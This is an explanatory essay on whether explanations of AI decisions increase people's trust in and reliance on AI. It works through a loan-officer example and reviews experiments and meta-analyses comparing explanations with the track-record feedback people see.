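# Does explaining an AI system's decisions make people trust it more?

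## What trust, explanation and complexity mean here

Banks, hospitals and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise people who decide, for example, whether to grant a loan, order a scan or treat a radar contact as hostile. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that even a specialist cannot easily trace how they turn data into advice. Researchers in explainable AI try to address this with explanations, which here means information for the user about how or why a system produced an output. Designers and regulators commonly expect explanations to make people trust AI more. Researchers have tested that expectation many times, and Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as mixed in their psychology review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

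The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. Some experimenters measure "trust" by people's answers to a questionnaire, others by whether people follow advice. "Complex" may describe a decision, a machine or a page of text. A single loan application can illustrate the differences between these meanings.

A self-employed electrician asks a bank for 20,000 euros to buy a van. The loan officer reads his file and estimates a 25% risk that he will default (fail to repay the loan). The bank's AI system estimates the risk at 50%. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 30%, so the officer would have approved the loan, but the system's advice is to refuse it.

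### Trust and reliance

The loan system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, whatever people think of it. One sign would be that about half of the applicants it gives a 50% risk of default do default. Everett and colleagues call this actual trustworthiness and distinguish it from perceived trustworthiness, the impression people form of a system. They point out that people form such impressions quickly and from little evidence, and that irrelevant features can mislead them. An engineer can make a system accurate but cannot program people to trust it. Adding an explanatory chart to the loan system does not change the system's own error rate, but it can change the officer's impression of the system, and through that her attitude and decisions.

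Attitudinal trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on a system. The idea comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor it. In their model, this willingness depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence (wanting to do the person good) and integrity (keeping to principles the person accepts). Ability varies from task to task, so they held that a question about trust should specify the task. The loan officer may trust the system's estimates for salaried staff but be wary of its estimates for the self-employed.

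Mayer and colleagues also distinguished being willing to take a risk from taking it. In their model, a person acts once her trust outweighs the risk she sees, so with the same amount of trust she can act on a small loan but hesitate over a large one.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines such as autopilots and ships' navigation systems. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine. They also separated trust from reliance, a distinction that most of the experiments depend on: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Reliance means following the system's advice or moving towards it, and some researchers call it behavioural trust. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention,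 and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. Mayer's definition of trust is closer to the intention than to the attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, links them by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk.

Suppose a researcher asks the loan officer whether she trusts the system, and she says no because she has seen it go wrong with self-employed applicants. An hour later she follows its advice and refuses the electrician. Her answer may still have been sincere. She has forty files to clear by Friday, she is unsure of her own judgement about irregular incomes, and her manager wants a written justification only when she departs from the system's advice. A questionnaire would record her distrust, while the bank's records would show that she does as the system advises. Lee and See list workload and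 self-confidence among the things that affect reliance separately from trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works with a colleague he does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him.

People in experiments have done much the same. Everett and colleagues report a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their judgements about equally for both. People also say they trust a system but don't use it. Lee and See note that this is sometimes because they have no time to switch it on, or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. A study that measures only stated trust or only use therefore cannot show what happened to the other.

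Everett and colleagues list twelve questionnaires for trust in AI, and at least five include statements about understanding, such as "I was able to understand why things happened". If a researcher adds all the answers into one total, an explanation can raise the "trust" score just by making the system easier to understand, even if no one becomes more willing to depend on it. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about any finding that explanations raise trust on a questionnaire, at least until one has read the questions.

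Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and what the machine can really do calibration. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Reliance refers to behaviour. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and overreliance means following it when it is wrong. People can rely on a system regardless of how trustworthy it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that when nobody told people the correct answers, an always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and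 an always-right one 38% of the time.

### Can people trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting an AI system at all. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that trusting someone requires confidence in them, a belief in their competence and some vulnerability to their actions. It also requires believing that they will act out of goodwill or because they ought to, and it leaves open the possibility of betrayal. On this view, an AI system has no goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible. It can let the loan officer down but cannot betray her, so she relies on it rather than trusts it. Ryan also worries that calling for "trustworthy AI", as a European Commission expert group had done, draws attention away from the people who build and use the systems. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection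 to speaking of trust in AI back to the premise that whoever is trusted must be human.

One reply is philosophical. *Keep Trusting* offers a framework in which the word "trust" legitimately applies to AI systems and identifies the ethically important side of how people design and use them. Everett and colleagues give an empirical reply. Even if the philosophers are right about what trust is, they argue, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and the evidence is that they do. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". The definition that Mayer and colleagues gave in 1995 leaves room for something like this, because it limits trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop, for example, takes a risk on the rain without trusting the weather. On that definition,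 whether people can be said to trust an AI system depends largely on how they see it.

Ryan would not be persuaded, since he regards trust that rests on a mere appearance of agency as misplaced. But this disagreement changes very little for the experiments. If he is right, the officer's questionnaire answer describes confident reliance, which the researcher has mislabeled as trust. The officer would still give the same answer and do the same thing with the electrician's file.

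### Weight of advice

Many experiments measure reliance with a number called the weight of advice. The person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. The measure is how far she moved, as a fraction of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The loan officer's first estimate was 25% and the system's was 50%. If her final estimate is 40%, she has moved 15 of the 25 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 15 / 25 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, 0.5 means she moved halfway to the system's estimate, and 1 means she adopted it.

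The weight can also be below 0 or above 1. If the officer ends at 75%, it is 50 / 25 = 2.0, because she took the advice as a sign that the risk was high and went well past it. If she ends at 20%, it is −5 / 25 = −0.2, because she moved away from the advice. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, call these overshooting and contradicting. Averages can hide both. If two officers have weights of 2.0 and −0.2, their average is 0.9, which makes it look as if both nearly adopted the advice.

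The experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) include weight of advice because it separates people who move towards a prediction from people who were already near it. The distance between the final estimate and the advice doesn't show this difference. An officer who ends at 50% may have started at 25% and changed her mind, or started at 48% and hardly needed the advice. However, weight of advice is unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the advice. With a first estimate of 48% and advice of 50%, a final estimate of 53% gives a weight of 2.5, though the officer moved by only five points. Ahn and colleagues dropped every case in which the first estimate lay within 15 percentage points of the advice.

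*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) explains that weight of advice requires numerical estimates, so it cannot be calculated for a choice between options. When people only choose, researchers count how often they go along with the advice, a coarser measure that can lead to a different conclusion. The officer whose final estimate is 40% is over the bank's limit of 30%, so she refuses the loan and counts as having followed the system. Had her final estimate been 29%, she would have granted the loan and counted as having ignored the system, even though the advice had moved her estimate a little (a weight of 0.16).

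Neither measure depends on whether the electrician pays back his loan. Ahn and colleagues see this as an advantage because it separates what the person did from how accurate the machine was. But it has also led to two meanings of "overtrust" in the literature. In their paper, it means overshooting the advice, which gives a weight above 1. In much other work, it means accepting advice that turns out to be wrong, which is more clearly called overreliance. An explanation that raises the weight of advice from 0.3 to 0.6 has increased reliance, but whether that helps the bank depends on whether the person's or the machine's estimates were more accurate.

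### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have tried out several quite different things under the name of explanation. For the electrician's application, the main ones might look like this.

| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer sees |
| --- | --- |
| General account of the method | A note that the system learned from 60,000 past loans and combines income, debts, payment record and years in business |
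| Feature importance | A bar chart: from an average risk of 20%, his debts add 22 points, two missed payments add 12 and his income takes off 4 |
| Counterfactual | "With 6,000 euros less debt, the estimated risk would have been 28%." |
| Similar examples | The files of five past borrowers with much the same debts and income, three of whom defaulted |
| Written reasons | "His debts already take up a third of his income and he missed two payments last year. He would struggle with another instalment." |

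The general account is the same for every applicant, so the officer cannot learn from it why this man got 50%. It is a form of transparency, the disclosure of how a system works overall. Feature importance can be general or specific to one case. Ahn and colleagues tested both. Some participants saw a bar chart of the inputs that counted most across all predictions, and others saw a chart for the case in front of them. The chart in the table is for a single case.

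The officer can use these explanations in different ways. The counterfactual is probably more useful to the electrician than to her, since he can learn from it what to change before he applies again. She can draw her own conclusion from the outcomes of the similar examples, and she may decide that a florist and a roofer are poor guides to an electrician. The chart shows her that the missed payments counted for 12 points. She can look up whether he missed them, but she has no obvious way to find out whether 12 points is the right amount, so she still has most of the work of checking the estimate to do.

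Written reasons are the easiest to read, because they sound like a colleague talking. They also raise most sharply the question of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually caused the output. A program could write those sentences about debts and instalments from the file alone, without using the calculation that gave 50%, and the officer couldn't tell from her screen.

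A statement of accuracy differs from an explanation. If the bank tells the officer that the system has been right about four loans in five, she learns its track record but not how or why it reached any result. The two often appear together on a screen, so researchers have to vary them separately to learn which one influenced people.

### Three meanings of "complex"

The popular view that explanations work in simple cases and fail in complex ones is hard to assess until someone specifies what is complex.

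Task complexity is how hard the decision is for the person to make unaided. A loan application from a nurse with a steady salary and no debts is easy to judge. The electrician's is harder because his income is seasonal and the van he wants to buy might bring in the work that pays for it.

Method complexity is how hard the system's procedure is to follow. One bank may use a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debts and missed payments, so a clerk could redo the sum by hand. Another may combine the results of a thousand decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the file. Either bank can use its procedure for both the nurse and the electrician. Lee and See meant this kind of complexity when they argued that trust guides reliance where a machine is too complicated for anyone to understand completely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*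 also examines method complexity, and one of its comparisons is between a clear model that uses few features and a black box that uses many.

Explanation complexity is how much effort an explanation takes to read and use. The counterfactual in the table takes a few seconds to read. A chart with forty bars takes much longer, and so would ten pages of legal prose about a simple scorecard.

A case can be complex in one of these ways and simple in another. Ahn and colleagues asked people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, which is hard to tell from a list of ratings. The advice came from a model that combines many decision trees, but the explanation was a bar chart, and no participant reported difficulty understanding the system. A reviewer sorting studies into "simple" and "complex" could justify either label for this one.

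The same loose use of "complex" can make compatible results seem contradictory. Suppose one bank gives its officers feature charts for easy and hard applicants and finds that the charts help more with the hard ones. A second bank replaces its scorecard with the thousand trees, keeps the same mix of applicants, and finds that explanations stop helping. The first bank reports that explanations are most useful in complex cases, and the second reports that they fail in complex cases. Both are right, because the first is describing complex applicants and the second a complex model. Averaging their results would wrongly suggest that complexity makes no difference.

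In practice, the three kinds of complexity also tend to rise together. A hard applicant like the electrician has a longer file, which may lead the bank to use a model with more inputs, and more inputs mean more bars on the chart. If the officer then ignores the explanation, the bank cannot tell whether the electrician's income was too hard to judge, the model too complicated or the chart too long. To find out, it would have to change one of them and keep the other two the same, for instance by giving the officer the same file and model but a chart with four bars instead of forty.

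## The case that explanations build trust

Many people who want AI systems to explain themselves believe that people hesitate to depend on something they can't understand. They expect an explanation to help people understand the system and so make them more willing to depend on it.

Suppose the loan officer sees only that the system puts the electrician's risk of default at twice her own estimate. She cannot tell whether that figure reflects something she missed or comes from treating his seasonal income as a string of lost jobs. It is sensible for her to hold back, because if she follows the system and it is wrong, she will have turned away a good customer without being able to tell him why.

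Now suppose she also sees the feature-importance chart. She can find the missed payments in his file and satisfy herself that the system used something a lender should consider. The chart gives her some evidence of the system's ability and integrity, which Mayer and colleagues argue trust partly depends on. If it had shown 30 points for his postcode, she would have had a good reason to reject the estimate.

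At its strongest, the argument requires only that explanations raise trust when the system's reasons are good and a lack of understanding had kept the person from trusting it.

One objection is that people take aspirin and board aeroplanes without understanding how either works. A defender can reply that both have long records of working, which a new AI system lacks. Some researchers think that a good record matters more than an explanation for AI too. Another reply draws on research into how well people think they understand human experts.

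### Doctors, algorithms and the feeling of understanding

Patients are often reluctant to use medical AI, even where it outperforms doctors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, investigated why in five experiments with 2,699 participants. They found that people saw the algorithm as a black box. People also overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions, which made the algorithm look worse by comparison.

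According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services*, the researchers then gave some participants an explanation in the form of a single diagram of what matters in a photograph of a mole: its asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Without the diagram, people rated their understanding of the algorithm at 4.2 on a seven-point scale and their understanding of a doctor at 5.3. With it, the ratings were 5.7 and 5.8. Their intention to use the algorithm rose from 4.6 to 5.3, about the same as for the doctor.

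Cadario and colleagues also ran a field study on Google Ads, with a sample of 14,013, for an app that detects skin cancer. They found that this kind of explanation worked there too, so the effect is not limited to people answering researchers' questionnaires, though responding to an advertisement is very different from acting on a diagnosis.

This is about the best evidence for the argument, because the same experiments show people's reluctance, their lack of a feeling of understanding, and the effect of giving them that feeling. But people only reported that they felt they understood, and the researchers had just shown that people can feel they understand a doctor's decisions when they don't. A diagram that takes half a minute to read may well create the same false sense of understanding an algorithm. The diagram also explained the method only in general, so it could not help a patient judge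 whether the algorithm was right about her own mole.

### DARPA and the European Commission

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe two kinds of people the programme was meant to help. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge collections of data and recommends activity to investigate. Many recommendations are false alarms, so she needs to know why the software made each one. The other is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to know how the vehicle makes decisions so he can use it properly on later missions.

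Eleven teams built systems that could explain their output, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In the twelfth team's model, an explanation first changes the user's mental model, which is her understanding of what the system does and where it fails. That understanding then affects how well she does the task and how much she trusts the system. DARPA planned to test this partly by comparing the same system with full, partial and no explanations.

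DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, which is different from simply raising trust. The psychologists' model also allows for both appropriate and inappropriate trust. If the loan officer learns from an explanation that the bank's system handles self-employed applicants badly, she should trust it less with the electrician's file. Her score on a trust questionnaire would fall, but the explanation would have met DARPA's standard. An experiment that finds only that trust went up therefore does not show that DARPA's goal was met.

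Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides about the programme, reports user studies with 12,700 participants, most of whom worked through an experiment without supervision. They preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. This preference does not necessarily mean more trust, since the loan officer could be glad to have the chart and still not change her estimate. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is closer to what DARPA wanted. However, they improved people's performance only on tasks that were hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could interfere with that performance.

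In one of the programme's projects, on self-driving cars, people could give the car advice in words, and the car changed its behaviour in response. Turek reports that this raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Perhaps people want to be able to correct a system as well as understand it, and trust it more when they can.

The European Commission's expert group on AI tied explanation to trust more directly in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which made "explicability" one of four ethical principles and described it as crucial for building and keeping users' trust. The group wanted AI's processes to be transparent and its decisions to be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect, partly because a person cannot properly contest a decision without such information. If the bank refuses the electrician, he has a claim to know why, whether or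 not the answer makes him or the loan officer trust the system. The case for giving explanations could therefore survive even if they had no effect on trust.

### How strong is the link?

Atf and Lewis (2025) tried to measure the link between explainability and trust across the literature. They selected 90 of 1,305 studies and pooled their results in a meta-analysis. The average correlation was 0.196.

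A correlation of 0 would mean that trust was no higher, on average, for more explainable systems, and a correlation of 1 would mean that trust rose with explainability in a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so explainability would account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. If the figure came from an experiment with two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, a randomly chosen person from the group with explanations would have a higher trust score than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 times in 100 if explanations made no difference.

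Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it counts as weak on the scale they use in the paper, and "weak" seems the better word. Chance is still a poor explanation for the result, because the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.174 to 0.218, well above zero.

The interval is narrow because the 90 studies together contain a lot of data, but it describes the average, and the studies differed a good deal. Atf and Lewis used a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to vary between studies, and they report an I² of 78%. I² is the share of the variation in the studies' results beyond what chance differences, such as those between participants, would produce. That variation may come from differences in the systems, tasks, kinds of explanation or measures of trust.

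If the studies were of similar size, these figures would roughly place the true correlation between 0 and 0.4 in most settings. A bank that adds explanations to its loan system might therefore see almost no change in trust or a fairly large one, and it can't predict which from the average of 0.196.

Most of the 90 studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the result is better evidence about attitudinal trust than about reliance. It may also be somewhat inflated, because several common trust questionnaires include statements about understanding the system. When a study asked the same people to rate a system's explainability and their trust in it, a general liking for the system could have raised both ratings.

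The analysis also largely left out generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Its average comes mostly from systems like the bank's, which classify cases or predict numbers, so it may not hold for a chatbot.

### Does the trust come from understanding?

A correlation between explanations and trust fits the argument, but it could also arise if people trust any system that comes with a professional-looking chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, examined whether understanding links the two.

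The researchers took seven graphics of the kind that specialists use to explain a model's output. One showed which inputs counted most in predicting credit risk, and another was a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a short text for each graphic, explaining how to read it and what it meant in that case. The researchers recruited 128 participants online. Half saw all seven graphics without the texts and then all seven with them, and the other half saw them in the reverse order. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

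With the texts, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Trust rose for 56% of participants, stayed the same for 23% and fell for 20%.

Truss and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. The intermediate variable here was understanding. The texts raised it by 0.351 points on average. When one participant's understanding rose by a point more than another's, her trust tended to rise by 0.682 points more. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the rise in trust that goes with the rise in understanding:

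indirect effect = 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

0.255 = 0.239 + 0.016

After accounting for understanding, the remaining direct effect is 0.016, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The 95% interval for the indirect effect is 0.115 to 0.380. An earlier run with 63 other participants and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, had similar results.

The people who reported more trust were largely the people who reported more understanding, which is what we would expect if the argument is right. If trust had risen mostly among people who felt no better informed, the direct effect would have been large, and it would have been hard to attribute the result to understanding.

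But the researchers could only assign texts to participants, not control how well they understood. Fluent prose might give people a good impression of a system, which would make them agree more readily with any favourable statement about it. Both ratings would then rise together, and the results would look the same even if understanding did nothing to produce trust. Trust could also come first, since someone who has decided that a model is sound may feel that she has understood it. Truss and colleagues accept that their design does not establish a cause, and that a logical-sounding text may create only an illusion of understanding. They did not test whether anyone had understood a model correctly.

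Some of the gain from the texts may have come from good news about performance. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end by describing how the tool helps real users, and to include improvements in accuracy where they were available. Participants therefore read in the circuit board text that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which is closer to a track record than to an explanation of how the model works. The circuit board was also one of the two graphics where the texts raised understanding and trust the most.

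The rise in trust may also have come from people guessing which version they were supposed to prefer, since everyone saw charts both with and without the helpful text. The researchers therefore also compared people on only their first set of seven graphics, before anyone had seen the other version. The texts still raised understanding, by 0.349 points, but trust was only 0.095 points higher, with an interval from −0.126 to 0.315, so there may have been no effect on trust.

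Truss and colleagues do not think this weakens their main result, because the comparison uses only half the data and the estimate of 0.256 from their main model lies inside the wider interval. Those are fair points, but a bank would normally give its loan officers only one version of a screen. The comparison between people who had seen only one version is therefore closer to what would happen at a bank, and it leaves the effect on trust uncertain.

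Both versions also included the graphic, so the experiment compared a hard-to-read explanation with the same explanation plus some help, rather than with no explanation. In the terms used earlier, the help made the explanation less complex without changing the model. Participants who seldom used such graphics gained the most, and understanding rose most for the two graphics that people had found hardest. This fits the argument quite well, because an explanation should help most where people understand least. But it may partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who starts at 4 out of 5 has little room to improve.

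### When people had to choose

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured people's reliance on the AI instead of asking them about trust. They also tested understanding by checking whether people could predict what the AI would do.

Their 236 participants estimated the prices of houses in a Dutch dataset. The researchers divided them at random into four groups. One got no explanation of the AI's predictions, one got feature-importance scores, and two got different forms of counterfactual. An ordinary counterfactual, like the earlier one about 6,000 euros less debt, gives a single value for each change. An interval counterfactual gives a range, so the electrician might be told that with 6,000 to 9,000 euros less debt, the estimated risk would have been below 30%. The officer can learn a little more from the range about how the system treats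 debts in general. In the experiment, the counterfactuals described changes to a house that would have lowered the AI's prediction by 50,000 euros.

The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction, along with any explanation for their group, and estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the details of the house and guessed both the true price and the AI's prediction. Then they saw the answers and the explanation.
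3. For the last 30, they saw the details of the house and chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Errors cost them points, and points improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

The study measured reliance by the choice people made in the last part. They saw no prediction or explanation when they chose, so the choice reflected what they already thought of the AI from the earlier parts.

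Participants given interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those given no explanation, but participants given feature-importance scores or ordinary counterfactuals did not. This difference appeared only when participants could see all ten features of the house. When the researchers hid three features, as they did in half of the choices, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanations made no detectable difference.

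One plausible reason is that people who lack information about a house have little confidence in their own estimate, so they rely on the system even without an explanation. The loan officer might do the same if two pages were missing from the electrician's file. An explanation is less able to increase reliance when people already have another reason to rely on the system.

Only the group given interval counterfactuals differed significantly from the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are superior to the other kinds, but their results don't establish this, because the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The scores for ordinary counterfactuals were in the same direction, and a larger experiment might have found an effect for them as well.

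The results on understanding fit the argument less well. In the first part, the interval group estimated prices more accurately than the group without explanations. But in the second part, where people had to predict the AI's output, no group did significantly better than any other. If the interval counterfactuals had taught people how the AI worked, the interval group should have predicted its output better. People seem to have relied on the AI more without becoming measurably better at predicting it.

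Perhaps the interval group learned something that this test did not pick up. Or perhaps they found the AI useful, since it had helped them estimate prices more accurately and they had seen the true price after each attempt. In that case the explanation built trust by helping people get good results, not by making the system easier to understand.

The extra reliance probably did them no harm. In all four groups, people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. But the experiment used only one, fairly accurate model, so it cannot show whether the interval group would have been quicker to reject a bad one.

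## The case that track record matters more than explanation

In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, people saw the true price after each of their early estimates, so they learned how often the AI came close. Some researchers think this kind of experience matters most and explanations add little. They argue that people come to trust a system much as they come to trust a weather forecast, by noticing whether it was right. The loan officer would learn more from seeing what happened to the last fifty applicants than from a chart about the electrician.

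Earlier research gave this view some support. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, in which people's trust depended on both the accuracy they read about and the accuracy they observed. They also cite a 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people avoid an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* did not follow a model more closely when they could see how it worked. But few researchers had tested explanations and track record in the same experiment, which is the best way to compare their effects.

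### The speed-dating experiments

Ahn and colleagues ran such an experiment twice, with 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 through Prolific. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely each couple was to want a second date. They saw both people's ages and races, how the two had rated each other on six qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and how well their interests matched.

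Participants judged 12 couples on their own, then went through the same 12 again with the AI's estimates and could revise their answers. The first two couples were for practice. The AI was right about 79% of the time on couples outside its training data, and its estimates were better than the participants' on average. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accurate answers.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. Two groups saw no explanation, two saw a general feature-importance chart, and two saw a chart for the specific couple. After each final answer, one group in each pair also learned whether the couple had gone on a second date. This outcome feedback could change how participants treated the AI's advice about the next couple.

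The table shows the effects on reliance (weight of advice) and on the error in people's final answers. Each figure is the midpoint of a 95% interval, in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers usually vary.

| What participants received | Reliance, first experiment | Reliance, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
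| General chart | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chart for the couple | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback clearly increased reliance in both experiments, with intervals of 0.163 to 0.443 and 0.103 to 0.439. Of the chart results, only the one for the general chart in the first experiment had an interval above zero, and barely (0.009 to 0.289). That result disappeared when the researchers changed their rule for dropping cases in which the first estimate was already close to the advice. They found no sign that charts and feedback worked better or worse in combination.

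Ahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that explanations led to "no robust improvements in trust", but the charts probably did raise reliance slightly. All four estimates for the charts are positive. When the researchers pooled the two experiments and tried three other rules for dropping cases, the interval for the couple's own chart was above zero under two of those rules. Feedback raised reliance two to four times as much as the charts did.

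Even the effect of feedback was modest. If weights of advice followed a bell curve, a person who got feedback would rely on the AI more than a person who didn't about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if feedback made no difference. For the charts, the figure would be 53 or 54. The meta-analytic correlation of 0.196, which comes mostly from questionnaires, would correspond to 61 times in 100.

Changes in reliance from one couple to the next fit the idea that people learned from the AI's record. Participants who received feedback tended to rely on the AI more after following it on the previous couple, but their reliance fell if following it had made their answer worse. Participants who received no feedback showed neither pattern.

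However, people also learned about their own performance from the feedback. In the first experiment, the screen showed the participant's guess and the AI's guess side by side, with a score for each. For example, a loan officer who learns that she misjudged six of her last ten applicants has a reason to use the system even if her opinion of it hasn't changed. The experiments can't distinguish greater trust in the AI from lower self-confidence.

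They also used only an AI that usually beat the participants. Feedback about a poor system should make people rely on it less, so a bank can expect outcome feedback to bring trust closer to what the system's performance justifies, but not necessarily to raise it.

### Why accuracy barely improved

Since the AI was better than the participants, relying on it more should have made them more accurate. Feedback reduced errors in the first experiment, but in the second the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. The charts made no detectable difference in either. Across the two experiments combined, feedback had no detectable effect on squared error, which gives more weight to large misses and determined the participants' bonuses.

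The reason seems to be that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. With feedback, they overshot the AI's advice in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without it, and moved away from the advice in 7%, compared with 3%. Large and small errors both became more common. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, calls it irrational to move from 25% to 75% when the AI's estimate is 50%. But there may be some logic in overshooting. The feedback was always yes or no, and someone who has seen several 70% predictions end in a second date might well start answering 90%.

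A short track record can also mislead. A system that is right 79% of the time will get six or fewer right in about one of every seven sets of ten cases, and a system that is right only 60% of the time will get eight or more right in about one of every six. A loan officer who judged two such systems on ten applicants each could therefore prefer the worse one.

### Clinicians who rated explanation above accuracy

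A study of healthcare workers seems to contradict this. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to evaluate 16 short written scenarios involving clinical AI. The scenarios varied in eight features. Three concerned the system's results, including its accuracy, and five concerned how it worked and who backed it, including whether it could explain its decisions.

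Explainability had a large effect on the ratings (0.63), and stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among the clinical team (0.64) mattered as much as explainability or slightly more. Ríos-Díaz attributes 80% of the total effect to the five features that were not about results. That share is partly due to the size of the group, since five of the eight features would account for 63% if all eight mattered equally. Still, the average feature in that group had more than twice the effect of the average feature about results.

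Both sets of findings can be true, because the studies differ in at least three ways.

The speed-dating participants saw for themselves how accurate the AI was, whereas the clinicians only read a percentage in a vignette. If the bank tells the loan officer that its system is right about four loans in five, she has to take the bank's word for it, and she doesn't know whether the figure holds for self-employed applicants. Following thirty of her own applicants and seeing what happened to them would give her evidence of her own about the kind of people she deals with.

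Still, stated accuracy sometimes matters a great deal. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that when US adults considered AI-assisted medical visits, accuracy outweighed every other attribute. They preferred systems that performed at least as well as medical specialists, a comparison that means more to most people than a percentage alone. A vignette study's results also depend on the figures it uses, and comparing 85% accuracy with 90% will probably show a smaller effect than comparing 60% with 95%.

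The measures also differed. Ahn and colleagues recorded what people did when money was at stake, while the clinicians rated systems they were not using. It is easy to approve of explainability when it is only described and takes no effort to use. Each clinician also saw many vignettes and could notice which features changed between them, which may have exaggerated the effects. Seeing both versions of the graphics may have done the same in the experiment by Truss and colleagues.

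Finally, the participants were lay people in one case and clinicians in the other. Clinicians may have to justify a decision to a patient or a colleague, and so have more use for reasons. But when Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 healthcare professionals in *Towards HCXAI*, clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the Spanish vignettes do not show a fixed preference among clinicians.

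Some of what the Spanish clinicians valued may be track record in another form. People are usually familiar with an interface because they have used it, presumably without serious problems. A team that agrees about a system may be drawing on its members' experience with it. If so, the clinicians did care about how well AI performs, but trusted their own and their colleagues' experience more than reported performance figures.

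Because all three differences occur together, the two studies can't show how much each one matters. To find out, researchers could give clinicians a long run of cases, vary explanations and outcome feedback separately, and record their ratings and decisions.

### Decisions without feedback

Ahn and colleagues compare their task to the work of loan officers, doctors and judges who use AI to make decisions about other people. The comparison is weaker because their participants learned the outcome straight after each decision. If the loan officer refuses the electrician, she will never know whether he would have repaid, and even if she approves him, she may not know for years. Her records will show only what happened to the people she approved, so she cannot use them to check whether the system is too harsh on the people she turned down.

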